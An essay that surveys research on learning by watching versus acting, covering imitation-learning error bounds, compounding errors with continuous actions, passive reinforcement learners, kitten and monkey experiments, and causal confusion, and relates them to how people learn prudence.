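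Suppose the learner chooses from *P* candidate policies and sees *n* demonstrations, each a complete run of *H* steps. The total reward for a run lies between 0 and *R*. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

8*R* × log(2*P*/δ) / *n*

with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ allows for an unlucky set of demonstrations. The limit doubles if the range of rewards doubles, and halves if the learner sees twice as many demonstrations. Squaring the number of candidates roughly doubles it. The horizon doesn't appear in the formula at all. For a task that the learner either passes or fails (*R* = 1), with a million candidates and δ at 5 per cent, 1,400 demonstrations are enough to limit the loss to 0.1, whether the task takes 50 steps or 5,000.

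The horizon can still affect the loss indirectly. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then *R* equals *H*, and the loss can grow in proportion to the horizon. The number of candidates may also depend on the horizon. A learner that chooses separately among *P*₁ candidates at each step has *P*₁ to the power of *H* combinations, so log *P* is *H* times log *P*₁. The table gives the limits without constants.

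| Rewards | One policy for all steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total of at most *R* | *R* log *P* / *n* | *HR* log *P*₁ / *n* |
| Up to 1 per step (*R* = *H*) | *H* log *P* / *n* | *H*² log *P*₁ / *n* |

The quadratic penalty remains only when every step carries a reward and the learner needs a separate policy for each step. Most programs that learn by imitation use a single network for every step, so they avoid the penalty if the other assumptions hold.

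Foster and colleagues prove this by comparing whole runs. The learner and the expert face the same situations until the learner first does something the expert wouldn't do. The chance that the learner departs from the expert at some point in its own run therefore equals the chance that it would have done so at some point in one of the expert's runs, and the demonstrations are evidence of how large that chance is. After departing, the learner may lose all the remaining reward, but never more than *R*.

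The earlier example of a policy that errs once in a thousand steps shows why the length of a task matters less than it seems. Over 1,000 steps, it makes a mistake in 63 per cent of runs. But a candidate that disagrees with the expert somewhere in 63 per cent of his runs has only about one chance in 22,000 of agreeing with ten complete demonstrations, so training would almost certainly rule it out. A longer task gives a faulty policy more opportunities to fail, but it also makes each demonstration longer and so more likely to expose the fault. Ross and Bagnell's theorem still holds, because it concerns how much a given error rate could hurt performance, and Foster and colleagues addressed the separate question of which errors are likely to survive training.

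The guarantee is weaker if the expert's choices vary at random, because one unexpected action no longer rules out a candidate. The loss then falls only in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. When every step carries a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with *H*², even for a learner with a single policy. Interactive learners face the same difficulty in general.

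### What interaction can still add

DAgger's guarantee depends on what Foster and colleagues call the recoverability parameter, μ, which is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert driver can always bring the van back to its lane after losing three steps' reward, μ is 3. But μ equals the reward for the whole journey if one wrong turn at the start can leave the van in a ditch until the end.

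With *P* candidates and *n* rounds of practice, DAgger's loss is at most proportional to

μ*H* × log *P* / *n*

When μ is a small fixed number, this grows only in proportion to the horizon. A learner that copies with logarithmic loss and a single policy also achieves this growth, with a bound of *H* log *P* / *n* that doesn't include μ. DAgger seemed clearly better than copying, but its bound is smaller than this one only if μ is well below 1, meaning that even the worst mistake loses much less than one step's reward.

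If the learner instead needs a separate policy for each step, DAgger's limit is roughly μ log *P* / *n*, compared with *R* log *P* / *n* for copying. In a task of 1,000 steps where no single mistake lowers the total reward by more than 3, DAgger's limit is over 300 times smaller.

Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method can beat copying on every task. Their example is a task with two situations, two actions and two candidate policies, in which μ is 1. Any learner will lose at least a fixed multiple of *H*/*n* for some combination of expert and reward, even if it can ask the expert what to do in every situation it reaches and knows how its actions change the situation.

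Interaction can still bring large benefits in particular tasks, and Foster and colleagues describe some. In one, the expert's first move varies in a complicated way, while the second is simple. A learner that only copies must master the first move, but an interactive learner can make a poor first move and learn how to correct it. Similarly, an apprentice cook might never reproduce his master's seasoning but still learn from her how to rescue a stew he has oversalted.

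In another of their tasks, the expert never enters the one situation that would reveal which policy he follows. A learner that goes there on purpose and asks for advice can identify the policy almost at once. DAgger doesn't help, because it doesn't look for informative situations. A trainee negotiator could get the same benefit by breaking off practice talks to find out what his teacher would do next.

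Foster and colleagues admit that these examples are somewhat contrived. A more ordinary reason to interact is that the learner may be unable to represent the expert's policy. If even the best policy it can represent disagrees with the expert at a small proportion of steps, the loss can again include an extra factor of *H*. Foster and colleagues leave open how much interaction helps in that case.

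### Walking, shooting and closing brackets

Foster and colleagues tested the theory on tasks whose length they could vary. In Walker2d, a simulated stick figure walks by moving its joints, and in Beamrider, an Atari game, the player shoots enemies. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers recorded their runs, trained new networks of the same design to copy them, and scaled the rewards so that the expert's average stayed at 1. As the runs grew from 50 to 500 steps, the copier's shortfall stayed about the same in Walker2d and shrank slightly in Beamrider, perhaps because longer runs contain more examples.

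In the text experiment, a small language model had to finish a string of brackets by closing every open one in the right order. The copier did worse as the strings grew longer. Foster and colleagues think this is because longer strings require a more complicated policy, which would increase log *P*. A rough measure of complexity, based on the size of the numbers in the expert's network, also rose with length. In a simple driving game where a car changed lanes to avoid obstacles, both the measure and the loss rose more slowly.

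These results fit the theorem, but the conditions were favourable. The copier had the same design as the expert, so it could represent the expert's policy, and nobody can be sure of that when a program copies a person. The experiments also give little reason to credit the logarithmic loss in particular, because in Walker2d and the driving game an older method that penalises the squared difference between actions did about as well.

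### When small errors grow

The theorem assumes that the learner can match the expert exactly. A program can make the same chess move as an expert, but it will hardly ever turn a wheel by precisely the same angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that a learner who sees *n* points on a smooth curve may predict the rest to within about 1/*n* and still be slightly wrong almost everywhere. Every run therefore departs from the expert's at the start, and the outcome depends on whether these small errors shrink or grow.

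They prove in their main theorem that errors can grow exponentially with the horizon even when the system is stable, meaning that the effect of a small push quickly fades, both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. They assume that the expert never acts at random and responds similarly to similar situations. The learner has only the demonstrations and doesn't know how the system responds to its actions. Its policy must also be simple, which means that it responds smoothly, considers only the present situation, and varies by the same random amount everywhere if it varies at all.

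Under these conditions, in some tasks the learner's error in use is about 1.05^*H* times its error on the demonstrations, apart from a constant factor. Here *H* is the number of steps, and the error in use grows with *H* until it reaches a ceiling. The factor 1.05^*H* is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. This holds however the learner uses the demonstrations, even if it knows how bad each outcome is.

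The proof uses two worlds that look identical in the demonstrations. In a simplified version, an error of *x* becomes ρ*x* at the next step in one world and −ρ*x* in the other, where ρ > 1. A correction of −ρ*x* removes the error in the first world but more than doubles it in the second. No correction proportional to the error works in both worlds. In the full theorem, a learner could stay safe in either world by doing nothing, but then it wouldn't be copying the expert.

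Reversing a trailer poses a similar difficulty, because the trailer swings the opposite way from the car. Someone who has only watched an expert back one up in a straight line may know how to hold the wheel, but not which way to turn it when the trailer starts to swing.

The learner lacks knowledge of how the world responds, and acting is only one way to get it. Simchowitz and colleagues note that a learner who knew how the system worked could avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep the system stable. For the trailer, a sentence in a manual might provide that knowledge.

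They reach a more pessimistic conclusion about systems that stay steady only under the expert's control. If such a system can vary in enough independent ways, the error can double at every step. No policy learned from the expert's ordinary demonstrations can prevent this in every case, however complex it is and even if it remembers everything that has happened.

In a simulation of the stable case, ordinary behavior cloning got better at predicting the expert on demonstrations it hadn't trained on as training continued, but it did worse in use. Even random actions did better than the trained policies. But the researchers had designed this system to be difficult. Foster and colleagues saw no exponential growth in error in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. Error can therefore grow exponentially when a program copies movements, but it doesn't always.

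### Remedies that leave the learner watching

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that behavior cloning can work with continuous actions if the expert's demonstrations are varied enough to cover the states near his usual path and his control keeps the system stable. The error then grows at most in proportion to the horizon.

Later the same year, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analysed two practical remedies in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. One is action chunking, in which the learner carries out several predicted actions before observing again, as the robots that Zeng and colleagues studied did. If the system is stable without control, the effects of earlier errors fade during each chunk instead of provoking a bad correction at every step. With long enough chunks, which can still be fairly short, the learner's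 error when it acts stays within a constant multiple of its error on the demonstrations, however long the task is.

This offers another explanation of why robots often do better when they look less often. Zeng and colleagues traced much of that advantage to things the expert relied on and the robot couldn't see. Zhang and colleagues also found an advantage in a simulated tool-hanging task, where the robot had complete information and the expert was a program whose choices depended only on the present situation. Carrying out several actions mattered more than merely predicting them, as their theory implies. Both explanations may be right for different tasks.

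Chunking can do harm when the system is unstable, because it means carrying out several planned actions without checking the results in between. A driver on ice can't safely close his eyes for three seconds, even if he has planned his next three movements of the wheel well. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, chunking ruined performance.

For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding noise to the expert's actions. A random push alters each action the expert chooses, but the recorded action is the one he intended. The push takes him slightly off course, so the following steps show how he recovers. The learner trains on both these demonstrations and ordinary ones. If the expert's control keeps the system stable and everything responds smoothly, the learner's error grows at most in proportion to the length of the task.

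In HalfCheetah, one round of noisy demonstrations worked about as well as DAgger's repeated rounds. In a simulated humanoid, noisy demonstrations were more reliable, partly because DAgger had to gather examples from poor runs by half-trained policies. Zhang and colleagues conclude that near-optimal imitation doesn't require repeated interaction with the expert, though they haven't established how much interaction would add to noisy demonstrations. They also acknowledge that random pushes may be undesirable in delicate work.

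Pomerleau had to calculate what the road would look like from off course, but here the expert actually goes off course while the learner still only watches. The lyre pupil who only listens could learn how to recover from a late entry if someone kept jogging the teacher's elbow and making him come in late. This is also a reason to read about commanders who survived storms and betrayals. Their histories teach more about recovery than campaigns that went smoothly or ended in disasters no one could recover from.

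### Stopping in unfamiliar situations

A watcher who hasn't seen enough to act well might still learn to recognise this and stop. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, consider a program that trains in one environment and works in another, where the same actions have different effects. Their example is a self-driving car that has learned on dry, sunny roads and meets a blizzard. Ordinary behavior cloning would still make it choose a steering angle, but they want it to pull over.

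The SeqRejectron algorithm first finds all the candidate policies that match the expert's demonstrations. It picks one to act and a few others to check it. The program continues while they all give the same action for the present situation, and it stops the first time they differ. This makes sense because if policies that fit the demonstrations equally well differ about what to do now, the demonstrations aren't enough to determine the right action.

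The number of checking policies can be small, however long the task is. Suppose someone draws 20 policies at random in the same way from those that fit the demonstrations. The chance that a particular one disagrees with the acting policy before all the others do is at most one in 20, so 19 checking policies will usually reveal a problem no later than a twentieth would. Goel and colleagues extend this argument to the worst case. This matters because the program most needs to check against the expert's policy, and it doesn't know which one that is.

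The program is guaranteed to stop only rarely in the environment where it trained, and to do nearly as well as the expert in the new environment until it stops. For experts who don't act at random, both the chance of stopping unnecessarily and the shortfall from the expert's performance fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of demonstrations. If the same policy is used at every step, the length of a run matters only through the total penalty the run can incur.

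The program still needs records of the situations the same expert met in the new environment, though not of what he did in them. Dashcam footage of good drivers in snow would do, even without a record of their steering. The basic guarantee also ignores what happens after the program stops, and stopping in the middle of a motorway could be worse than driving badly. Goel and colleagues therefore analyse a version in which the expert takes over, and they limit the total loss over the whole journey, so the learner seldom hands over the car when it is already sliding off the road.

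The people who repeatedly watched the dart thrower lacked this kind of restraint. A program that stops when its candidates disagree comes closer to docility, but stopping only works if someone else can take over. Regulus could have refused to dictate harsh terms to Carthage, but he couldn't have stopped in the middle of his last battle to wait for a better general.

### How far the assumptions hold for prudence

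The most demanding requirement is the number of demonstrations. With a million candidate policies and δ at 5 per cent, Foster and colleagues' formula guarantees nothing until the learner has seen about 140 complete runs, because before then the limit is larger than the whole reward. Nobody watches 140 lives closely from beginning to end. The requirement is easier to meet in a narrow field such as lending, where a bank clerk may see hundreds of loans through to repayment or default. People also begin with expectations about how sensible people behave, so they have fewer candidate policies to consider. A learner may also do well after far fewer demonstrations than the guarantee requires.

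The requirement that the expert use one policy throughout is easier to meet than it may seem. A mother who treats her son differently at four and at fourteen can still be following one policy that responds to different situations. It is harder to be sure that the learner can represent the expert's policy. It helps that an apprentice has the same kind of mind as his master, but the theorem also assumes that the apprentice can see whatever the master's choice depends on, and often he can't.

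Some decisions are close to the discrete case. A city either accepts a treaty or refuses it, so a watcher can choose exactly as a wiser person would. But the tone of the reply is a matter of degree, and a watcher will always get it slightly wrong. Friends usually forgive a clumsy sentence, but in talks between hostile governments, a slightly cold answer may draw a colder one. Watching smooth negotiations prepares a watcher poorly for such talks unless the watcher also sees experts recover from bad moments or already knows how the other side is likely to respond.

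Most adults know something about how people react from their own dealings with others. Someone who has quarrelled and made peace many times has a rough idea of which responses make a quarrel worse, and can use it when studying other people's negotiations. This supports the suggestion that readers of Polybius need some practice before history can teach them much. Practice may teach them how people react, which lets them learn the rest from examples.

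None of these theorems deals with the difference between judgment and command. A program carries out whatever action its policy selects, so it can't select the right action and then fail to take it, as a person can.

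## Kittens and game-playing programs that received the same data without acting

When a learner who acts learns more than one who watches, the reason could be the acting itself or the different things he usually sees. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein separated these two causes by giving pairs of kittens almost the same view while only one kitten in each pair walked. In 2021 three researchers ran a similar experiment with programs that play video games. In both experiments the passive learner usually failed where the active one succeeded, and the experiment with programs shows much more clearly why.

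### The walking kitten and the carried kitten

In *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior*, Held and Hein described an experiment with ten pairs of kittens, each pair from a different litter. One kitten in each pair wore a harness attached to a kind of roundabout, which turned as the kitten walked. The other rode in a basket on the same roundabout, and a mechanical linkage made it follow the walker's movements, such as turning left or going towards the centre. The rider could turn its head and move its legs, but its leg movements did not move the basket. Stripes covered the surrounding wall, and a post in the middle hid the kittens from each other. Between sessions, the kittens lived in darkness with their mothers and littermates.

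Each pair spent three hours a day in the apparatus, starting when the walker was big enough to pull the other kitten. *Hard-to-Find Classics 10*, a teaching summary of the experiment, gives the duration as six weeks, and other accounts give eight. But the same summary reports that every walker passed the first test within 63 hours, or 21 daily sessions, and most within about 33 hours, or 11 sessions. Held and Hein gave each pair the next test on the day its walker passed the first, so most of the carried kittens had probably spent less than two weeks in the basket by then.

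In the first test, someone lowered the kitten towards the edge of a table. A kitten with normal sight stretches out its paws before it touches the surface. All the walkers came to do this, but none of the carried kittens did after the same number of hours. Blinking at an approaching hand followed the same pattern. The other main test was the visual cliff, where a kitten on a narrow bridge can step down to a shallow side or to one that looks deep. Each kitten had twelve trials. The walkers chose the shallow side all 120 times and the carried kittens 64 times out of 120, about what one would expect if they couldn't tell the difference.

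The carried kittens put out their paws normally and avoided the deep side after Held and Hein let them move about freely in the light for two days. This quick recovery makes it unlikely that their eyes or nerves had wasted away. Before the first session, the kittens' pupils had also reacted normally to light and their eyes had followed a moving hand. Fear of the unfamiliar test room doesn't seem to explain the difference either, because the two groups appeared equally excited or afraid.

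In 1970 Hein and colleagues let kittens walk with only one eye open and carried them with only the other open. The kittens later avoided the cliff when they used the first eye but not when they used the second, so a general reluctance to move can't explain the result. The same researchers found that kittens that had been carried first took longer to learn a simple visual response once they could walk. Riding in the basket may therefore have been harmful in itself, perhaps because it taught the kittens that what they saw didn't depend on how they moved.

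The most serious criticism is that the passengers may have paid less attention. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues showed kittens that couldn't walk toy cars racing round a track, to hold their attention, and these kittens did learn to tell the deep side from the shallow one. Walk thought they learned because they were paying attention. But his kittens, like the passengers, weren't completely passive. They moved their heads a great deal as they followed the cars, and may have learned about depth from that.

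Held's studies of adults point to another difficulty. People who wore prisms that shifted their view sideways adapted if they walked around but not if someone pushed them in a wheelchair. They also didn't adapt when they steered the wheelchair themselves, even though they were choosing where to go. They seem to have needed experience of how walking in particular changed what they saw. But several other laboratories found that people adapted about as well when someone else moved them, and by the late 1970s most researchers thought that moving oneself helps but isn't essential.

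### A program that trained on another program's games

The carried kitten saw what the walking kitten saw, but it had no information about the walker's leg movements. A fairer test of watching would give the passive learner that information too. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with pairs of programs that learned to play 57 Atari video games. Both programs in a pair learned from the same data, but only one chose the actions that produced it. They called this arrangement a tandem, after the bicycle on which only the front rider steers.

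Each program was a neural network that estimated how many points would eventually follow from each possible move. To play, it picked the move with the highest estimate, apart from an occasional random one. Training adjusted the estimate for a recorded move towards

points scored at once + γ × estimated value of the best next move

where γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later points count for less. The two networks had the same design but started from different random numbers. The active one played 200 million moves. Throughout, both trained on the same samples from its latest million moves, in the same order. The passive network therefore received every situation, move and score that the active one learned from. When the researchers had it play, it generally did far worse.

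Ostrovski and colleagues attribute this mainly to moves that the active program rarely made. Suppose a game has 18 possible moves and the active program makes a random one every hundred turns. A particular move that it doesn't favour will then come up about once in 1,800 turns. Suppose also that the favoured move is worth 10 points and this one 4, but a network estimates this one at 11. The active program would then play the move, score badly and correct the estimate. The passive program can't test the move, and its records contain little to contradict the estimate. The mistake therefore remains until the passive program has to play, when it chooses the bad move every time.

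The two networks gave similar values to the moves that the active program usually made, but agreed less about the others. Halfway through training, they preferred different moves in more than three-quarters of the recorded situations, on average. The records were complete, but they suited the active network better. Its own errors determined which moves it tried, so its games tended to expose those errors. The passive network had different errors, which those games were less likely to expose.

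The passive network may also have been compounding its own errors, since each adjustment depends partly on the network's own estimate of the next move's value. To test this, the researchers replaced these estimates with the active network's, so that both networks trained towards identical targets. The passive network no longer overestimated the value of its moves relative to the active one, but it still played badly in all but the easiest games. Pong was one of the easy games, because it has only three moves and a wrong one often does no lasting harm. Training the passive network more on the same records made it worse. It did better, relative to the active program, when the active program made more random moves, which fits the explanation that the records showed too few alternatives.

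### Starting from a good player's network

Ostrovski and colleagues tested whether the passive program failed only because it had never become good in the first place. They made an exact copy of a trained network. The original stopped learning but continued to play, and the copy trained on records of that play. The copy started out as good as the original, and the recorded games came from the same policy it started with, yet its performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games.

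The copy would have stayed as good as the original if it had stopped training, but it got worse because it kept training on a narrow set of records. Each adjustment to a neural network can also change its estimates for situations and moves that aren't in the sample, and the records contained nothing to correct those estimates. In one version, the copy learned only to predict the score that had actually followed each recorded move. Its predictions for those moves became accurate, but its play still collapsed.

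When the passive network trained to reproduce all the active network's estimates, including those for moves the active program didn't make, the performance gap between them shrank greatly and closed entirely in some games. The passive program still wasn't acting, so part of what it had lacked was information that a teacher could supply, as a chess master does when he explains to a pupil what was wrong with the moves he rejected.

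Training on a modest amount of its own play also helped the passive program. In this experiment both programs played and kept separate records, and the passive one trained on a mixture of the two. When 10 to 20 per cent of the mixture came from its own games, the gap between the programs became substantially smaller. With equal shares the gap disappeared, though a program trained on that mixture can hardly be called passive. The researchers describe this simple experiment as preliminary, and most of their follow-up tests used only four of the 57 games.

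Dataset Aggregation, the method that trained the racing kart, also puts learners in situations that result from their own actions, but an expert supplies the right action. The game-playing program had only the score to judge its moves by. In both cases, the learner's own play shows what it still needs to learn.

### Learning how the world works from someone else's records

The tandem programs learned what their moves were worth without learning how the game worked. One might expect a program that learns how the world responds to actions to depend less on who gathered the data, since a ball bounces the same way whoever throws it. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, tested such programs on 31 simulated tasks, including walking, handling objects and simple games.

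Their programs used DreamerV3, a method in which a network learns a world model that predicts what will happen after an action and what reward will follow. The policy trains on these predictions instead of in the task itself. The researchers compared three programs. The active program collected its own records. The tandem program trained on the same samples as the active one, in the same order, as in the earlier experiment. The third, which they call passive, could use the active program's complete records from the start.

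Both programs that never acted during training tended to do worse than the active one, especially the tandem program. The passive program sometimes improved faster at first, probably because it could learn from successful attempts straight away, but its results could become unstable later. A simple maze, in which only the active program managed to move a dot from one corner to the opposite one, shows what went wrong. Places on the active program's final route appeared in the records a median of 650 times, compared with about 55 for the passive program's route and about 37 for the tandem program's. The passive and tandem programs had moved into places where their models predicted badly, and the bad predictions led them further off course.

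Chen and colleagues attribute this to a lack of self-correction. A policy that practises inside a model will find any place where the model wrongly predicts a high reward. An active program goes there and corrects the model with the data it collects, while a program trained only on records keeps practising for a reward that doesn't exist. Passive and tandem programs still did worse than the active program, to varying degrees, when they had an equivalent world model, so the policy matters as well as the model.

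The researchers found that a program trained on records matched the active program's performance when it added some attempts of its own, on a schedule that adapted to how well it was doing. These attempts amounted to only 6 per cent of the recorded data. Records of someone else's exploration also helped, but an expert's records alone weren't enough. A learner who has to watch may learn more from someone trying things out than from someone who already knows what to do.

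### When records are large and varied

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns from a fixed record of actions and rewards without acting. This can work, although the tandem experiments might suggest otherwise. Before those experiments, *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi, 2020) described programs that learned to play Atari games well from another program's records alone.

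Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that the amount of data explains the difference. Agarwal's programs could draw on all 200 million moves of another program's training, from its first games to its best. The passive program in the tandem experiment also received data from the whole of another program's training, but at any moment it could train only on the latest million moves. When the researchers let it draw on a longer stretch, it did somewhat better, but this mostly delayed its decline. Their explanation is plausible, but this test doesn't confirm it.

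The learning method may also matter. The tandem programs used a method designed for learners that act. Methods designed for fixed records often keep the policy close to moves that the records cover well, or lower the estimates for moves they cover badly. Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that training is "unstable on (almost) any fixed data distribution", except in programs with strong safeguards of this sort.

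Agarwal's result is therefore still evidence that a program can learn to play well without acting. The 2025 experiments are consistent with it, since broader records reduced the disadvantage of not acting there too. But some other agent had to make the mistakes in those records. Polybius would have accepted this, provided that the learner did not have to make them itself.

### Monkeys that learned to fear snakes

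Rhesus monkeys can learn to fear snakes from a few minutes of watching. According to the abstract in PsychTable's *Wariness Around Snakes*, most monkeys from the wild in one experiment showed considerable fear of real and toy snakes, while most raised in a laboratory reacted only mildly. Susan Mineka and colleagues (1984) then let monkeys without this fear watch their parents react to snakes. *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* reports that five of the six soon became afraid and remained so in new surroundings. Their fear had not diminished three months later, according to In-Mind's *Origins of Common Fears*.

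In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) tested whether monkeys would learn to fear anything that frightened another monkey. They filmed two monkeys reacting to a live snake and a very large toy one, then edited the tapes so that the same fearful behaviour seemed to be a reaction to either a smaller toy snake or artificial flowers. Twenty-two laboratory-reared monkeys each watched one of the two versions in twelve sessions over three or four weeks.

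Before and after watching the tapes, each monkey could reach over a toy snake or some flowers for food. Monkeys that had watched the snake tapes became slower to reach over the toy snake and showed more signs of distress, such as retreating or grimacing. Those that had watched the flower tapes reached over the flowers as readily as before. A second experiment, with twenty monkeys, gave the same result with a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. Cook and Mineka had shown in earlier work that monkeys could learn about the videotaped flowers when these signalled food, so the monkeys had not simply failed to notice the flowers.

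One of the two filmed monkeys had never lived in the wild and had learned to fear snakes by watching another monkey. Other monkeys could learn this fear from it, although nothing in the laboratory had bitten it. Watching can also teach calm. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* reports that monkeys that first saw another monkey behave calmly around a snake later acquired less fear, or none, from watching a frightened one.

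The frightened monkey never reached over the snake, yet the observer learned not to. The monkey's fear gave the observer information about an action that nobody took, which the passive game player lacked. Monkeys can also learn by watching ordinary successes and errors. In *Macaque monkeys learn by observation in the ghost display condition*, Ferrucci, Nougaret and Genovesio (2019) found that three monkeys could learn which of two objects earned a reward by watching a person, or even a computer, make the first choice.

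Fear of snakes, however, is an unusually favourable case for learning by watching. The observers already knew how to reach and retreat, so they had no new movement to learn. They also seem to have been readier to fear snakes than flowers. Cook and Mineka discuss this in light of the theory that evolution prepared primates to learn some fears quickly. The lesson was also inaccurate, because the snakes in the test were rubber. The observers hesitated to take food that was safe to take, and a monkey that never reaches for it can't find this out.

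### Control and judgment

The kittens and the programs had to learn control, meaning how to choose movements that would have the right effect from one moment to the next. Their own attempts were very useful for this and sometimes seem to have been necessary. The monkeys already had the control they needed and learned what to avoid. Prudence resembles the monkeys' task in one respect, since an adult deciding whether to lend his brother money already knows how to say yes or no. But he also has to carry out his decision in a conversation that may not go as he expects, which takes something more like control.

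The programs also failed partly in judgment. A network could accurately predict how a good player's moves would turn out and still be badly wrong about the alternatives. In Aquinas's terms, this is a fault in counsel and judgment, which come before command. It counts against assuming that someone who learns by watching will judge well and fall short only when he has to act.

It is unclear how far these results apply to people. The kittens had seen almost nothing before the experiment, and the networks started from random numbers, whereas an adult who watches others has already spent years making his own decisions. He can also ask people why they rejected an option. The proportions that worked for programs, 6 per cent or 10 to 20 per cent, cannot show how much practice a person needs, because nobody has measured the equivalent proportions in human lives.

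The clerk who takes a city council's minutes has an advantage over the passive program, because he hears councillors argue about the proposals they reject. But if he overrates one of those proposals, he will probably go on believing that the council missed an opportunity. A councillor who made the same mistake might persuade the others to adopt the proposal, and then find out that he was wrong.

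## The brake light and the hidden reasons for an action

The clerk who takes a council's minutes hears why the councillors reject a proposal, but many records leave out the reasons. Camera footage paired with steering angles shows what a driver did and roughly what he could see. It doesn't show which things in view he was responding to, or what he knew that the camera missed. A learner can therefore predict an expert's actions accurately for the wrong reasons, and nobody may notice until the learner has to act.

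### Braking because the light is on

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example. Two programs learn to drive by behavior cloning from the same recordings. The first sees only the road, while the second also sees the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both predict the recorded braking well, but only the first drives well, because the second has learned to brake when the light is on.

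Suppose the camera takes ten images a second and the driver brakes for three seconds to let a pedestrian cross. Thirty images show him braking, and in 29 of them the light is already on. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only for the first image and for one more when he releases the pedal. A light that is always in the same place is also much easier to find than a pedestrian. But when the program drives, nobody brakes first, so the light never comes on and the car doesn't stop.

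Researchers call this mistake causal confusion. It causes harm under distribution shift, because the light and the braking go together only while the driver is someone who looks out for pedestrians. Testing the program on recordings it hasn't trained on won't reveal the mistake, because the same driver made those too.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games by adding the player's previous action to the program's input. In the games, they printed it as a small number on the screen. All the programs predicted the expert's moves almost perfectly. Programs without the previous action approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while programs with it needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the program with the previous action predicted the expert's moves better than the one without it but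 played worse.

De Haan and colleagues also report a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A program given the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one without it, but it needed more than twice as many interventions (2.9 against 1.3 on average) and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The collision figures varied widely, so the exact ratio means little. De Haan and colleagues call these results strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic settings, though the longer input might also have worsened the program's performance in other ways.

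More demonstrations should eventually help if the learner can represent the expert's policy, because the rule about the light fails at the start of every stop. But this may take many demonstrations, since the rule is wrong in only two images out of thousands.

### Finding the cause with a few trials

Statistics alone may not identify the cause. In one of the control tasks, where a car has to get up a hill, de Haan and colleagues measured how much each of the program's three inputs revealed about the expert's action. The previous action, which was irrelevant, revealed more than one of the two real causes (0.65 bits against 0.38). After they controlled for the previous situation and action, none of the three inputs revealed much, so a researcher using a standard statistical method would have concluded that the expert was responding to none of them.

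Their own solution begins by training one network to act on any selection of its inputs. For each example, the computer hides a random selection of the inputs and tells the network which ones remain. This produces a policy for every guess about which inputs the expert was responding to. Three inputs allow eight guesses, and the 30 numbers that summarised a screen of Pong allow about a billion.

The program can then narrow down the guesses by acting. It completes whole runs with different selections of inputs, and a simple regression estimates how much each input raises or lowers the total reward, so the program doesn't have to try all billion selections. Another option is to query the expert on what he would do in the situations where the program's policies disagree most, such as when a pedestrian is ahead and the brake light is off.

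In the two control tasks, the program found the true causes within tens of runs and performed nearly as well as it did without the misleading input. A rival imitation method that also practises needed about 1,500 runs in one of them. Asking the expert helped after a few questions, whereas DAgger, which asks about the learner's situations without choosing the informative ones, needed hundreds of answers in one task and tens of thousands in the other. In the Atari games, acting helped but asking didn't. De Haan and colleagues think agreeing with the expert is an imperfect guide to scoring well.

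The method works best when each input describes a separate feature of the situation. Its results got worse when the three inputs in the hill task were scrambled. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) drops this requirement but assumes that each input always describes the same part of the scene. *GABRIL* (2025) uses human gaze to reduce the confusion. If a recording shows that the driver looked at the pedestrian and not at the dashboard, the learner has a clue to the driver's reason without having to act or ask.

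So this disadvantage of watching is real but can be easy to remove. A learner who knows what it is unsure about needs only a few trials. Sometimes a few answers are enough, and a watcher can get those if the expert is willing to talk.

### When the expert knows something the watcher can't see

A harder problem arises when the expert acts on a fact that, unlike the pedestrian, is missing from the record. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert has been told which box holds the prize, so he always opens that one. A program that learns from records of the expert will correctly predict that whichever box he opens contains the prize.

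Now the program has to choose a box without being told where the prize is, and it picks the first one at random. If it treats this choice as if the expert had made it, it will predict a prize with certainty, although the chance is one half. It would have made the same prediction after picking the other box.

The error is to confuse observing an action with performing it. Seeing a colleague who has read the forecast leave with an umbrella is evidence of rain, but taking an umbrella yourself without having read the forecast is not. In the notation of causal inference, the relevant probability is that of rain given *a* in the first case and given do(*a*) in the second, where *a* is the action of taking an umbrella.

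Ortega and colleagues also describe a gambling task that shows how far this can mislead a learner. There are five slot machines. The best one pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. For a player who has just tried machine 3, the two calculations are:

observing: new odds = old odds × chance the expert would play 3 × chance of the result

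performing: new odds = old odds × chance of the result

Suppose the program tries machine 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely if some other machine is best, so the odds that machine 3 is best, rather than any one of the others, should fall to a third of what they were. But the expert is six times as likely to play machine 3 if it is the best. If the program mistakes its own choice for the expert's, it also multiplies the odds by six, so each loss on machine 3 doubles the odds that it is the best.

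| Losses in a row on machine 3 | Probability that it is best, if the program treats the choices as the expert's | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 67% | 1% |

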